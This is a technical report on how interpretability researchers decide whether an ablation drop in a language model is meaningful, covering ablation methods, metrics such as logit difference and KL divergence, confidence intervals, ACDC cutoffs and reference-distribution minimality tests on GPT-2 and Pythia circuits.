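# Deciding whether an ablation drop matters: cutoffs, noise and statistical tests in circuit analysis

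## What an ablation drop measures and what must be decided about it

Circuit analysis is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained neural networks. Researchers use it to look for the small set of internal parts that produce a particular behaviour. Their main tool is ablation, which means switching a part off, running the model again and measuring how much worse it performs. The performance lost is the ablation drop. A large drop suggests that the behaviour depends on the part, and a drop near zero suggests that it does not. Many drops are small but not zero, and they differ from one prompt to the next. The field has no agreed rule for how large a drop must be, and how certain, before a part is called necessary, so researchers have to decide this themselves.

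### The IOI task and the parts of a transformer

Much of the literature uses the same example, a task called indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied it in GPT-2 small, an early language model with about 124 million parameters. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end in "Mary", because the correct answer is whichever of the two names has appeared only once. The paper's prompts are 15 fixed sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects.

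A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word), then converts the scores into probabilities. The logit difference on an IOI prompt is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time, and its average probability was 49%. GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, but researchers still try new methods on it first, including the one *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes for putting error bounds on ablation results.

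GPT-2 small is a transformer language model with 12 layers, each containing 12 attention heads and one MLP layer. Attention heads move information between token positions, and MLP layers process the information at each position. Each component reads from the residual stream, a running sum, and adds its output to it. Since a later component reads the sum of everything before it, one can draw an edge from each earlier component to each later one. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues count about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023).

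A circuit is a subset of these components or edges that supposedly carries out the behaviour. For IOI, Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a group called name movers copies the remaining name to the output. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) treats "circuit" as an operational term, because the subset that researchers find depends on how they draw the graph, select edges and measure performance.

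### Ways of switching a component off

Later components still read something from the place where an ablated component used to write, so the researcher has to supply a replacement value.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset, and zeroing the head removes that offset along with the information the head carries.

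Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a set of prompts. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of set matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". If they had averaged over IOI prompts, the ablation would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, because that is true of every IOI prompt. They also averaged within each template, so that each position kept its grammatical role.

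Resample ablation replaces the component's output with its output on one other prompt, usually a "corrupted" version of the original. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, generally recommend it because a researcher can change one property of the prompt and hold the others fixed. It therefore only reveals components that handle the difference between the two prompts. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a coding task in which both prompts of a pair contain the same variable name. The part of the circuit that copies the name gets the same value in both runs, so resampling misses it. The paper defends mean ablation partly for this reason. It acknowledges that an average may be a value the model never produces, but argues that such values should harm performance far more often than help it.

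Researchers can also choose how much to ablate, and this choice can change their conclusion. Ablating a whole head changes what every later component reads from it, while ablating an edge changes only what one receiving component reads from that head. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain this difference in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, which surveys such choices.

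All these ablations test whether a component is necessary given whatever else is still running. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the answer. Ablating just one of them causes no drop, because the other can still produce the answer. Something close to this happens in the IOI circuit. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named backup name movers, took over the copying. A small drop is therefore weak evidence that a component plays no part in the intact model. Drops can also be negative. Two heads in GPT-2 small push against the right answer, and cutting their direct path to the output raises the logit difference.

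### The drop on one prompt, the mean drop and the metric

Let m(x) be the model's score on prompt x under some metric, and let m′(x) be its score on the same prompt with the component ablated. The drop on prompt i is

dᵢ = m(xᵢ) − m′(xᵢ),

and the mean drop over n prompts is (d₁ + … + dₙ)/n.

For a fixed prompt and a fixed ablation, the drop is the same every time the model is run. The uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts and, under resample ablation, also from the choice of corrupted prompt. A claim about "the IOI task" covers every sentence the templates could generate, but the researcher has run only some of them. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) defines the target as the average effect over the whole distribution of prompts and corruptions, and treats the average over a dataset as an estimate of it. The paper subtracts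 in the opposite order, so its effects have the opposite sign. The rest of this report calls the target the true mean drop.

The size of an ablation drop also depends on the metric. Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most when metrics disagree, and *CircuitKIT (2026)*, a software toolkit for circuit discovery, uses it by default in its validation studies. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, and the logits are roughly a linear function of that sum, so a head that adds one logit to "Mary" changes the logit difference by about the same amount whatever the other heads add. Logit difference does not measure the effect of components that raise both names' logits equally, which is useful for studying how the model predicts one name over the other but a drawback for studying how it predicts that a name comes next.

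Log-probability is the logarithm of the probability of the right answer, and the usual training loss is its negative. It does reflect the effect of components that make names in general more likely. It also saturates, because once the probability of "Mary" is close to 1, raising her logit further barely changes it. Plain probability saturates too, and it exaggerates effects in the middle of its range. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

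Accuracy, the share of prompts on which the model ranks the right answer first, is the least sensitive of these metrics to partial damage. A logit difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". If an ablation reduces that difference by 0.30, "Mary" is still 26 times as probable, so accuracy in a comparison between the two names would not change.

KL divergence compares the whole distribution over next tokens before and after the ablation. If P(t) is the intact model's probability for token t and Q(t) the ablated model's, the divergence is the sum over all tokens of P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t)). It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the "drop" from an ablation is a rise in KL divergence. The measure detects heads that make the right answer less likely as well as heads that make it more likely, but it also picks up changes unrelated to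 the task.

### Three questions in one

"Does this component matter?" can mean at least three things:

1. Is the true mean drop different from zero?
2. Is it large enough to care about?
3. Is it larger than the drop from an arbitrary component?

More prompts help to settle whether a drop differs from zero, but they can't settle how large a drop must be to matter, which is a judgement about the purpose of the analysis. Comparing a drop with that of an arbitrary component requires measuring other components. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, made this kind of comparison when they restored heads one at a time in a corrupted run. They counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean effect. That standard deviation is calculated across heads, so the rule doesn't measure how much any one head's effect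 would change on a new set of prompts.

### Five prompts, worked by hand

Suppose a researcher ablates one head and measures the logit difference on five IOI prompts. The numbers are invented, but the intact model's mean matches the real mean.

| Prompt | Intact | Ablated | Drop | Absolute drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 3.5 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
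| 4 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mean | 3.56 | 3.26 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

The mean drop is 0.30 logits, or 8% of the original logit difference of 3.56. A researcher who keeps any component whose drop exceeds 1% of that difference, a cutoff with precedent in the IOI work, would keep this head.

The uncertainty in the mean drop of 0.30 can be estimated from the spread of the five drops. They differ from the mean by 0.6, −0.2, −0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, and the squares of these differences add up to 0.78. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of prompts, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.44, which measures how much the drop varies between prompts. Dividing that by the square root of the number of prompts gives a standard error of 0.44/√5, or 0.20, which measures how much the mean would vary from one set of five prompts to another.

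A 95% confidence interval extends a multiple of the standard error on either side of the mean. For five prompts, the t-distribution, which allows for having estimated the spread from so little data, gives a multiple of 2.78, so the interval runs from about −0.25 to 0.85. As Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, the 95% describes the procedure. If researchers repeatedly computed such intervals in valid applications, 95% of them on average would contain the true value. That does not mean this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it.

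The interval contains zero, so the data are consistent with a true mean drop of zero. Equivalently, the p-value is about 0.20, well above the conventional limit of 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the true mean drop were zero and every other assumption of the test held. A p-value this high does not show that the head is irrelevant, because the interval also contains 0.85, nearly a quarter of the model's logit difference, and five prompts are too few to distinguish a drop that large from zero. With the same mean and standard deviation over 20 prompts, the interval would narrow to between 0.09 and 0.51 and exclude zero.

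A very small drop can also differ clearly from zero. With the same spread, a mean drop of 0.01 logits over 100,000 prompts would have an interval from about 0.007 to 0.013, but it would be only 0.3% of the logit difference. Greenland and colleagues' list of 25 common misreadings includes the beliefs that statistical significance indicates importance and that non-significance indicates a small effect. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found persistent errors in every group, including researchers and people who teach statistics.

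The calculation uses the difference within each prompt, which removes the variation between easy and hard prompts. If the researcher had treated the intact and ablated scores as two unrelated samples, the standard error would have been 0.41, twice as large. The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent, which is doubtful when several share a template. *Adding Error Bars to Evals (2024)*, a guide to the statistics of testing language models, gives formulas for paired standard errors and for clustered standard errors, which are meant for data that come in related groups.

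The last column of the table shows absolute drops because some researchers average the size of each change and ignore its direction. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) do this in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* when they remove an edge from a circuit. The mean absolute drop here is 0.38, compared with a mean drop of 0.30, because the −0.2 on the third prompt no longer cancels part of the rest. A head that adds half a logit on half the prompts and subtracts half a logit on the others has a mean drop of zero and a mean absolute drop of 0.5. The mean absolute drop is useful for finding components with effects in both directions, but comparing it with zero is pointless because any component that has an effect scores above zero. KL divergence from the intact model has the same property, so with either measure the researcher needs a cutoff or a comparison with other components.

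The researcher cannot answer the third question from the table, because it covers only one head. If ten heads drawn at random gave mean drops between 0.25 and 0.40 on the same prompts, a drop of 0.30 would not be unusual, however precisely the researcher had measured it.

Testing many components raises the problem statisticians call multiple comparisons. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. If none of them had any true effect and a researcher tested each at the 0.05 level, about seven would appear significant by chance, as would about 1,600 of 32,000 edges. Asiaee points out that, for the same reason, picking the best-looking component from a scan and then reporting its ordinary interval overstates the evidence. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. It is strict enough that applying it to a scan of all 144 heads would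 widen the five-prompt interval to between about −1.9 and 2.5 logits.

### Four ways to decide

One approach is to call a component necessary if its drop exceeds a cutoff chosen in advance, as in the ACDC algorithm of Conmy and colleagues. A second is to compare the drop with a reference distribution, as Shi and colleagues do in their test for unnecessary edges, and require it to exceed the drops from components assumed to be irrelevant. A third, which Asiaee has developed furthest, is to put a confidence interval around the mean drop and accept only claims that hold across the whole interval. A fourth, which draws on the work of Méloux and colleagues, is to redraw the prompts many times, repeat the circuit search each time, and trust only the components that recur.

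## The view that a fixed cutoff on effect size is enough

The simplest rule is to choose a cutoff in advance and call a component necessary if ablating it causes a larger drop. The argument for this rule starts with how easy it is to generate prompts. Wang and colleagues drew names from a list of 100, so one IOI template gives 9,900 ordered pairs of names before the places and objects vary. A researcher can therefore shrink the standard error of a mean drop about as far as compute allows, until even a drop of 0.01 logits is clearly different from zero.

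Few components in a trained transformer are likely to have an average effect of exactly zero, because each one adds something to a residual stream that every later component reads. Given enough prompts, nearly all of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would pass a test for a non-zero drop, and the number that passed would depend mainly on how many prompts the researcher had run. The estimated size of a drop, by contrast, stabilises as prompts are added. Researchers can also choose a size cutoff to suit the analysis, setting it high if they want to diagram the main route by which "Mary" reaches the output and can accept a rough circuit, or low if they want to list every part that contributes to a behaviour.

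### The minimality test for the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues used effect size in this way to check their 26-head circuit for unnecessary heads. Let F(C) be the mean logit difference when the heads in circuit C run normally and mean ablation replaces the other heads. C \ K is the same circuit with a further set of heads, K, ablated. For each head v in the circuit, they looked for a set K of other circuit heads that gave a high minimality score:

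|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

The score is the size of the change when v is ablated after the heads in K have already been ablated. If K is empty, the score is the size of the effect of an ordinary single-head ablation within the circuit.

The set K accounts for redundancy, which can hide a component's effect when that component is ablated alone. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical chains of components, either of which can produce the answer. If K is the whole second chain, ablating any component of the first destroys the behaviour.

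GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy in its backup name movers. When Wang and colleagues ablated the three name movers, the two negative name movers, which normally lower the right name's score, lowered it less, and one of them began to raise it. Several heads that had helped only slightly became the main contributors. Wang and colleagues "arbitrarily" defined the backup name movers as the eight of these heads that had an effect above 2% and belonged to no other group. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers. The others are more mixed, and one of them mostly copies the wrong name. Wang and colleagues suggest that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, but they did not test this.

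Measuring how well a circuit reproduces the model does not reveal redundancy either. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, came within 0.1 logits of the full model's score, while the 26-head circuit fell 0.46 logits short.

The table shows five of the 26 minimality scores. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Head | Role | Heads already ablated (K) | Logit difference before | After | Score as a share of 3.56 |
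|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Detects the repeated name | The two others with this role | 1.90 | 0.60 | 37% |
| 8.10 | Steers attention away from the repeated name | The three others with this role | 1.01 | 0.24 | 22% |
| 11.10 | Pushes against the right name | The other negative name mover | 3.27 | 4.07 | 22% |
| 9.6 | Copies the remaining name | The two other name movers | 1.91 | 2.11 | 6% |
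| 9.0 | Backup for copying | All other name movers and the negative ones | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1% |

Every head in the circuit scored at least 1% of the original logit difference, or about 0.036 logits. Wang and colleagues reported the 1% as an outcome and did not derive it from an error rate or an argument about how small an effect can be and still matter, so other studies have little reason to adopt it as a cutoff. The lowest scores, for heads 9.0 and 11.9, come from a fall from 0.45 to 0.41 logits. Because both figures are rounded, the true difference could be between 0.03 and 0.05 logits. The same fall is 9% of the 0.45 logits that remained at that point, so a researcher who measured against the remaining performance would find these heads much less marginal.

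Being able to choose K also makes a head more likely to pass, because only one suitable K has to exist, and with 25 other heads in the circuit there are about 34 million possible sets. Wang and colleagues used the other members of the head's own group in most cases and chose K more carefully where that did not work. Suppose a head had a true mean effect of zero for every K, and each measured score had a standard error of 0.02 logits. With one K, the head's score would exceed 0.036 logits about 7% of the time. If the researcher tried ten sets and the errors were independent, at least one score would exceed 0.036 logits about 53% of the time.

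Even without noise, a high score is weaker evidence than the word "necessary" suggests. Head 9.0 passes because it contributes a little once almost every other copying head has been removed, which never happens in the intact model. Head 9.6 passes even though ablating it improved performance, because the score ignores the direction of the change. The test does show that each head can affect the answer in some state of the circuit, which is useful for listing everything the model could use. Wang and colleagues add that the exact choice of backup heads makes little difference to how the circuit behaves. This makes borderline cases less of a concern, but it also gives reason to doubt that those heads are needed.

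### How ACDC applies a cutoff to every edge

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery, applies a cutoff, τ, to each edge in turn. As Conmy and colleagues describe it, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the full graph. Run the model on the prompts and on their corrupted versions, and store the results.
2. Begin at the output node and work backwards towards the input.
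3. Take one edge that enters the current node and replace what it carries with the value from the corrupted prompt. Measure the KL divergence from the full model's predictions, averaged over prompts.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than τ compared with the graph as it stood before this step, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Move to the next edge and repeat on the pruned graph until no untested edge remains.

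The algorithm deletes an edge when D(G‖H′) − D(G‖H) < τ, where D is the average KL divergence, G is the full model, H is the current graph and H′ is the current graph without the edge.

The rule limits the damage at each step but not the total. When Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on Pythia-410m, a language model with about 410 million parameters, they used a τ of 0.00025. The algorithm deleted about 77,000 of 80,581 edges, and the final divergence was 0.285, more than a thousand times τ. (The formula in their paper compares the total divergence with τ, but a circuit with this much divergence could not have passed such a test.)

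The order in which ACDC tests edges matters because each decision depends on what it has already deleted. For example, a model might choose only between "Mary" and "John", with a logit difference of 3.56, and have three edges that each contribute 0.30 logits. Deleting the first edge raises the KL divergence by 0.0013, the second by another 0.0046, and the third by another 0.0088, because the divergence grows faster the further the predictions have already moved. With τ at 0.005, ACDC deletes the first two edges and keeps the third, even though all three contribute equally to the logit difference.

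Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer in which either of two heads was enough to produce the output. ACDC deleted the first head it tested, since the other still worked, and then had to keep the second. An edge with a redundant substitute may therefore be missing from an ACDC circuit only because the algorithm tested it first. The minimality test, by contrast, counts both heads as necessary, given a suitable K.

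By default, Conmy and colleagues tested later layers before earlier ones and, within a layer, higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones. On one task, in which a small model continues a sequence it has seen earlier in the text, they found that testing lower-numbered heads first within each layer was important for better results. They list both the order and τ as settings for the user to choose.

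### How researchers choose τ

Conmy and colleagues evaluated ACDC over a range of cutoffs and did not recommend a single value. They compared each resulting circuit with one that earlier researchers had found by hand, calculating the share of hand-found edges that ACDC recovered and the share of other edges that it wrongly included. Plotting the first share against the second gives a ROC curve. The area under the curve is 1 for a method that separates the two groups of edges perfectly and 0.5 for guessing, and it was 0.87 on the IOI task. Conmy and colleagues caution that the hand-found circuits probably contain some unnecessary edges and miss some important ones, so agreement with them is an imperfect measure of success.

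A sweep like this evaluates the algorithm across all cutoffs, but anyone who wants a particular circuit still has to pick a cutoff. Conmy and colleagues present circuits with cutoffs from 0.00398 to 0.5623, depending on the task and the metric. The choice has a large effect on what ACDC finds. In a small model that predicts variable names in Python documentation, a τ of 0.005 kept 258 of 1,377 edges, while a τ of 0.095 kept 34. The smaller circuit had a KL divergence of 1.2 from the full model, compared with 0.33 for the larger one.

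For IOI, a τ of 0.0575 gave a circuit with nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified by hand. It contained no negative name movers. When Conmy and colleagues lowered τ to 0.00398, the circuit included them, but it also included heads that the earlier work had not reported. No cutoff reproduced the earlier circuit exactly. The extra heads could be false positives or parts of the mechanism that Wang and colleagues missed, and the value of τ doesn't show which.

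Without a hand-found circuit to compare against, researchers have to judge τ by the properties of the circuits it produces. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this for a task in which Pythia models copy a token from earlier in a sequence. For each of five models, they tried 11 values of τ, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 0.000001. They kept only the Pareto-optimal results, those for which no other value gave both a smaller circuit and a lower KL divergence. From these they selected circuits that retained at least 80% of the model's accuracy, had a divergence below 0.5 and fell within an expected range of sizes, and a person made the final choice.

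This procedure makes the trade-off between size and faithfulness explicit, but it replaces one cutoff with several. The limit of 0.5 on the divergence appears to have mattered, because the chosen circuits for the two largest models had values just below it, 0.485 and 0.499. The selected τ also depended on the task. For Pythia-70m, it was about six times higher for subject-verb agreement (0.01) than for copying (about 0.0016). Bayat Makou and colleagues chose τ on a control set of prompts and applied it unchanged to all the groups of prompts they compared, so separate tuning could not have produced the differences between groups.

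Other researchers fix τ by convention. Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Ablating Transformers*, trained small models to use only a few of their components at a time and asked whether this made their circuits simpler. They set τ to 0.03 in every ACDC run, for ease of visualisation and to keep the comparison standard. An ordinary model's IOI circuit had 79 edges, while the best of the modified models had 30. A shared τ makes the procedure uniform, but it does not guarantee that the comparison is fair. A circuit can have fewer edges above 0.03 because the computation is more concentrated, or because every effect in that model is smaller. (The paper also describes a lower τ as giving a sparser circuit, which is the reverse of ACDC's rule.)

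Circuit size also differed a good deal among the modified models. In one version of the method, the circuit had 30 edges when four components could be active, 54 when two could and 36 when only one could. It is hard to say whether these differences are more than noise without knowing how much the count varies between training runs or sets of prompts.

Some recent work puts the cutoff on the performance of the whole circuit instead of on each edge. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which proposes a way to train a model so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges, compares how many edges are needed to recover 90% of the full model's accuracy. The trained models needed a median of 5.2 times fewer edges than the best alternative. A target of 90% is easier to interpret than a τ of 0.03 because it means the same thing for every model. The target is still a choice, though, and an edge can be in the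 circuit only because it was needed to get from 89% to 90%, and would be left out if the target were 85%.

### Keeping the top n edges

Another way to avoid choosing τ is to rank the edges by effect and keep the top n. Researchers often do this with edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the drop from ablating each edge without running the ablations separately. It multiplies the difference between an edge's normal and corrupted values by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the metric is to small changes in the edge's value. A variant called EAP-IG averages gradients taken at several points between the normal and corrupted inputs, so the estimate depends less on the gradient at any single point.

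Top-n selection gives circuits of equal size, which makes it easier to compare methods or models. It also doesn't require a threshold in particular units, so researchers can use it with logits, probabilities or KL divergence. But it always returns n edges, whether the task depends on ten or ten thousand. Choosing n sets a cutoff between the scores of edges n and n + 1, and the effect size at that cutoff differs between tasks. Researchers can read the result as a ranking, but they need a further argument to call every edge in the top n necessary.

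Ranking each edge separately can also produce a poor circuit. An edge is useful only if the edges leading into and out of it are also kept, and the edges with the highest individual scores may not form complete paths. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared EAP-IG with ACDC on the copying task at equal numbers of edges. In the four larger models, EAP-IG's top-n circuits recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79–99% for ACDC. To recover even half of the full model's accuracy, the top-n circuits in these models needed three to five times as many edges as ACDC's circuits. The comparison covered only one task and one family of models.

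### A cutoff without a scale of noise

Critics of fixed cutoffs object that a number of logits or units of KL divergence has no meaning on its own, partly because the same number can represent different amounts of change. In a model choosing between two names, reducing the logit difference from 3.56 to 3.26 produces a KL divergence of about 0.0013. If the model starts undecided, moving the logit difference by the same 0.30 produces a divergence of about 0.011. With τ at 0.005, ACDC would delete the edge in the first case and keep it in the second.

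A fixed cutoff also ignores sampling error. The head in the worked example had a mean drop of 0.30 logits, more than eight times the 1% figure from the IOI work (0.036 logits), yet its confidence interval over five prompts included zero. With the same spread between prompts, a researcher would need nearly 600 prompts before the interval around a drop of 0.036 logits excluded zero. Published analyses often use fewer, and Conmy and colleagues used 50 prompts from a single template for their IOI experiments. With 50 prompts, the standard error in this example would be 0.062 logits, which is larger than the 1% cutoff itself.

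The amount of noise can also vary between models that share a cutoff. Bayat Makou and colleagues used the same τ for Pythia-160m and Pythia-1.4b on the copying task, but memory limits restricted ACDC to 256 prompts for the smaller model and 64 for the larger. If the effects varied equally between prompts in both models, the standard errors would be twice as large in Pythia-1.4b, and more edges near the cutoff would fall on the wrong side of it by chance.

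Some cutoffs have a built-in scale. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses one to decide which of a head's attention weights are high. These weights add up to 1 across the d tokens that the head can attend to, so the average weight is 1/d. The cutoff is between 1.5 and 2.5 times that average, so it adjusts to the length of the text. Ablation drops have no equivalent average that follows from their definition. Even for attention weights, the authors chose the multiple after looking at the distribution of weights, and they leave better ways of setting it to future work.

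Defenders of cutoffs can answer that researchers don't have to rely on a single value. They can report how the circuit changes over the whole range of τ and let readers apply their own standard. Conmy and colleagues do this by plotting KL divergence against the number of edges, measuring the divergence on prompts that the algorithm did not use to find the circuit. *LAWFUL* (2026) builds the idea into its search by producing a series of circuits that recover at least 30%, 40% and so on up to 90% of the model's original score. After each stage, it tries to remove components in eight random orders and keeps the smallest result. This makes the result less dependent on any one sequence of tests, but it guarantees only that no single component added at that stage can be removed, not that the circuit is the smallest possible.

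A full curve is most helpful if it has a flat stretch, where the circuit stays the same over a wide range of cutoffs, because the exact value of τ then hardly matters. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not find one near their chosen settings. Raising τ from the next value below their setting to the next value above it cut the circuit for Pythia-410m from 5,949 edges to 2,073, although their main conclusions barely changed. Producing a curve with ACDC also takes a lot of compute. The threshold sweeps for that study took about 289 GPU hours, and single ACDC runs in *Circuit Condensation* took 3.4 to 5.9 hours on the two smallest graphs.

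It can also be hard to tell from the curve whether a single edge matters, because an edge that is kept at a high cutoff may be deleted at a lower one. Suppose that edges A and B can substitute for each other. Deleting A alone raises the KL divergence by 0.010, deleting B alone raises it by 0.005, and deleting both raises it by 1. ACDC tests A first. With τ at 0.02, it deletes A and then has to keep B. With τ at 0.007, it keeps A and can therefore delete B. *LAWFUL* avoids such reversals by never removing a component that it kept at an earlier stage, but its early choices then constrain all the later circuits.

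Reporting the curve makes the choice of τ less arbitrary, but each point on it still comes from a particular set of prompts and has sampling error. A researcher who needs a single value can take it from the data, for instance by using Shi and colleagues' test to find how large a drop must be to stand out from a reference distribution.

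## The view that a drop must beat the drops from irrelevant components

On this view, a component matters only if ablating it causes a larger drop than ablating most components that have nothing to do with the task. The drops from those irrelevant components form a reference distribution, which gives the researcher a scale for judging a drop that a fixed cutoff does not provide. However, it is hard to know which components are irrelevant, since that is what the analysis is meant to find out.

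### Inflated circuits

Shi and colleagues avoid this difficulty by adding edges to a finished circuit and assuming they are irrelevant. They then check whether removing an original edge changes the circuit's score more than removing an added one does. They call this a minimality test, like the one Wang and colleagues ran on the IOI heads, but it tests one edge at a time without searching for a helpful set K.

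The effect of removing edge e from circuit C is

δ(e, C) = E |s(C(x), y) − s(C₋ₑ(x), y)|

Here s is the task score, such as the logit difference, and y is the right answer to prompt x. C(x) is the model's output on x with every edge outside the circuit ablated. C₋ₑ is the same circuit without e, and E is the average over prompts.

As with any mean absolute drop, comparing δ with zero is pointless. Suppose an edge shifts the logit difference by normally distributed amounts that average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 logits. Its mean absolute change is about 0.08 logits. Over 50 prompts the standard error of that figure is less than 0.01, so a test against zero would find the edge significant by about nine standard errors, even though it neither helps nor hurts on average. The test therefore needs a reference distribution, which Shi and colleagues build as follows:

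1. Draw a random path from the model's input to its output that contains at least one edge outside the circuit, and add it. The result is an "inflated" circuit.
2. Pick one of the new edges at random, remove it from the inflated circuit and record δ.
3. Repeat many times. They drew 10,000 reference edges for each of the two circuits in GPT-2 small and 1,000 for each circuit in a smaller model.
4. Count the share of reference edges whose δ is smaller than that of the original edge being tested.

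They add a whole path because a single added edge would often be unconnected at one end. If nothing in the circuit feeds into the edge, or nothing carries its signal to the output, removing it changes nothing.

The null hypothesis is that the original edge has a larger effect than over a fraction q* = 0.9 of all possible reference edges. If the true fraction were exactly 0.9, the number of reference edges with smaller effects than the original edge in n draws would follow a binomial distribution with mean 0.9n. The p-value is the probability, under this distribution, of a count no higher than the observed one. Shi and colleagues reject the null hypothesis and call the edge unnecessary if the p-value is below α = 0.05. When they test m edges, they apply the Bonferroni correction by using α/m for each. A circuit fails the test if it contains at least one unnecessary edge.

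Shi and colleagues present this as a principled way to set a threshold like ACDC's τ. With unlimited draws, the test becomes a fixed cutoff at the 90th percentile of the reference effects, and the researcher chooses q* instead of a number of logits. This cutoff can't be used directly as τ, because ACDC usually measures a rise in KL divergence and does so on a graph it has already partly pruned.

### Results for six circuits

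Shi and colleagues applied the minimality test and two others to six circuits. Two come from Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformers, so the true circuit is known. One program reverses a sequence, and the other computes the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. The induction circuit, in a two-layer model, completes a repeated phrase, for example by predicting "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs". The Docstring circuit, in a four-layer model, predicts the next variable name in Python documentation. The other two are in GPT-2 small: the IOI circuit and the Greater-Than circuit, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

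The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to do better on a given prompt. The independence test checks whether ablating the circuit leaves a model whose score is statistically unrelated to the full model's.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, reversal | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr, proportion | Pass | Pass | Pass |
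| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Contradictory |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The paper gives two incompatible results for Docstring. In the main text, Shi and colleagues judge the Docstring circuit minimal and explain that its reference edges all have effects of approximately zero. In an appendix, they judge only the induction and Tracr circuits minimal and report that fewer than half of the Docstring edges differ significantly from the reference distribution. Both statements remain in the final conference version, so neither is safe to cite as the result.

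The caption of their results table also conflicts with the definitions of the tests. According to the caption, a tick means the null hypothesis was rejected. In the minimality test, rejection means the circuit contains an unnecessary edge, so by the caption the Tracr circuits would have failed. But the text describes them as passing, and the table above follows the text.

To see how much the failures matter, Shi and colleagues removed edges cumulatively, starting with those that had the smallest δ. They could remove about half of the Greater-Than circuit's edges with no loss of faithfulness, and about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges with little loss. The plots run to 234 edges for Greater-Than and 963 for IOI, so that is roughly 120 and 190 edges. This is stronger evidence than the individual tests that the circuits contain unnecessary edges, because it shows that the edges can be removed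 together. As they removed more edges from the IOI circuit, faithfulness sometimes improved and sometimes worsened, which they connect with heads that push against the right answer.

The Tracr results are some evidence that the test does not flag edges as unnecessary when a circuit needs them. They are weaker evidence about whether it detects edges that really are unnecessary, because the Tracr circuits contain none. A researcher could check this by adding known irrelevant edges to a compiled circuit and counting how many the test flags.

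### The burden of proof

Under this null hypothesis, an edge counts as necessary until the data show otherwise, so a weak test passes more edges. When a researcher has to show that a drop differs from zero, a weak test passes fewer. With 50 edges to test, the corrected α is 0.05/50 = 0.001. If the researcher drew only two reference edges, an original edge that lost to both would still stay in the circuit, because the probability of two losses under the null hypothesis is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which is above 0.001. With 20 reference edges, an original edge could stay by beating only 13 of them.

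With more draws the test becomes stricter. Using the normal approximation to the binomial distribution, the researcher rejects an edge if the share it beats is below

0.9 − 3.09 × √(0.9 × 0.1/n)

where 3.09 is the number of standard errors that corresponds to a one-sided α of 0.001. With 1,000 draws the limit is about 87.1%, and with 10,000 it is about 89.1%. An edge that beats 88% of the reference edges is therefore necessary by the first test and unnecessary by the second. The model, the edge and the prompts are the same in both cases, and only the number of reference edges has changed.

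If the researcher instead treated each edge as unnecessary until shown otherwise, the limits would lie on the other side of 90%:

| Starting assumption | Share to beat, 1,000 draws | Share to beat, 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| The edge is necessary | 87.1% | 89.1% |
| The edge is unnecessary | 92.9% | 90.9% |

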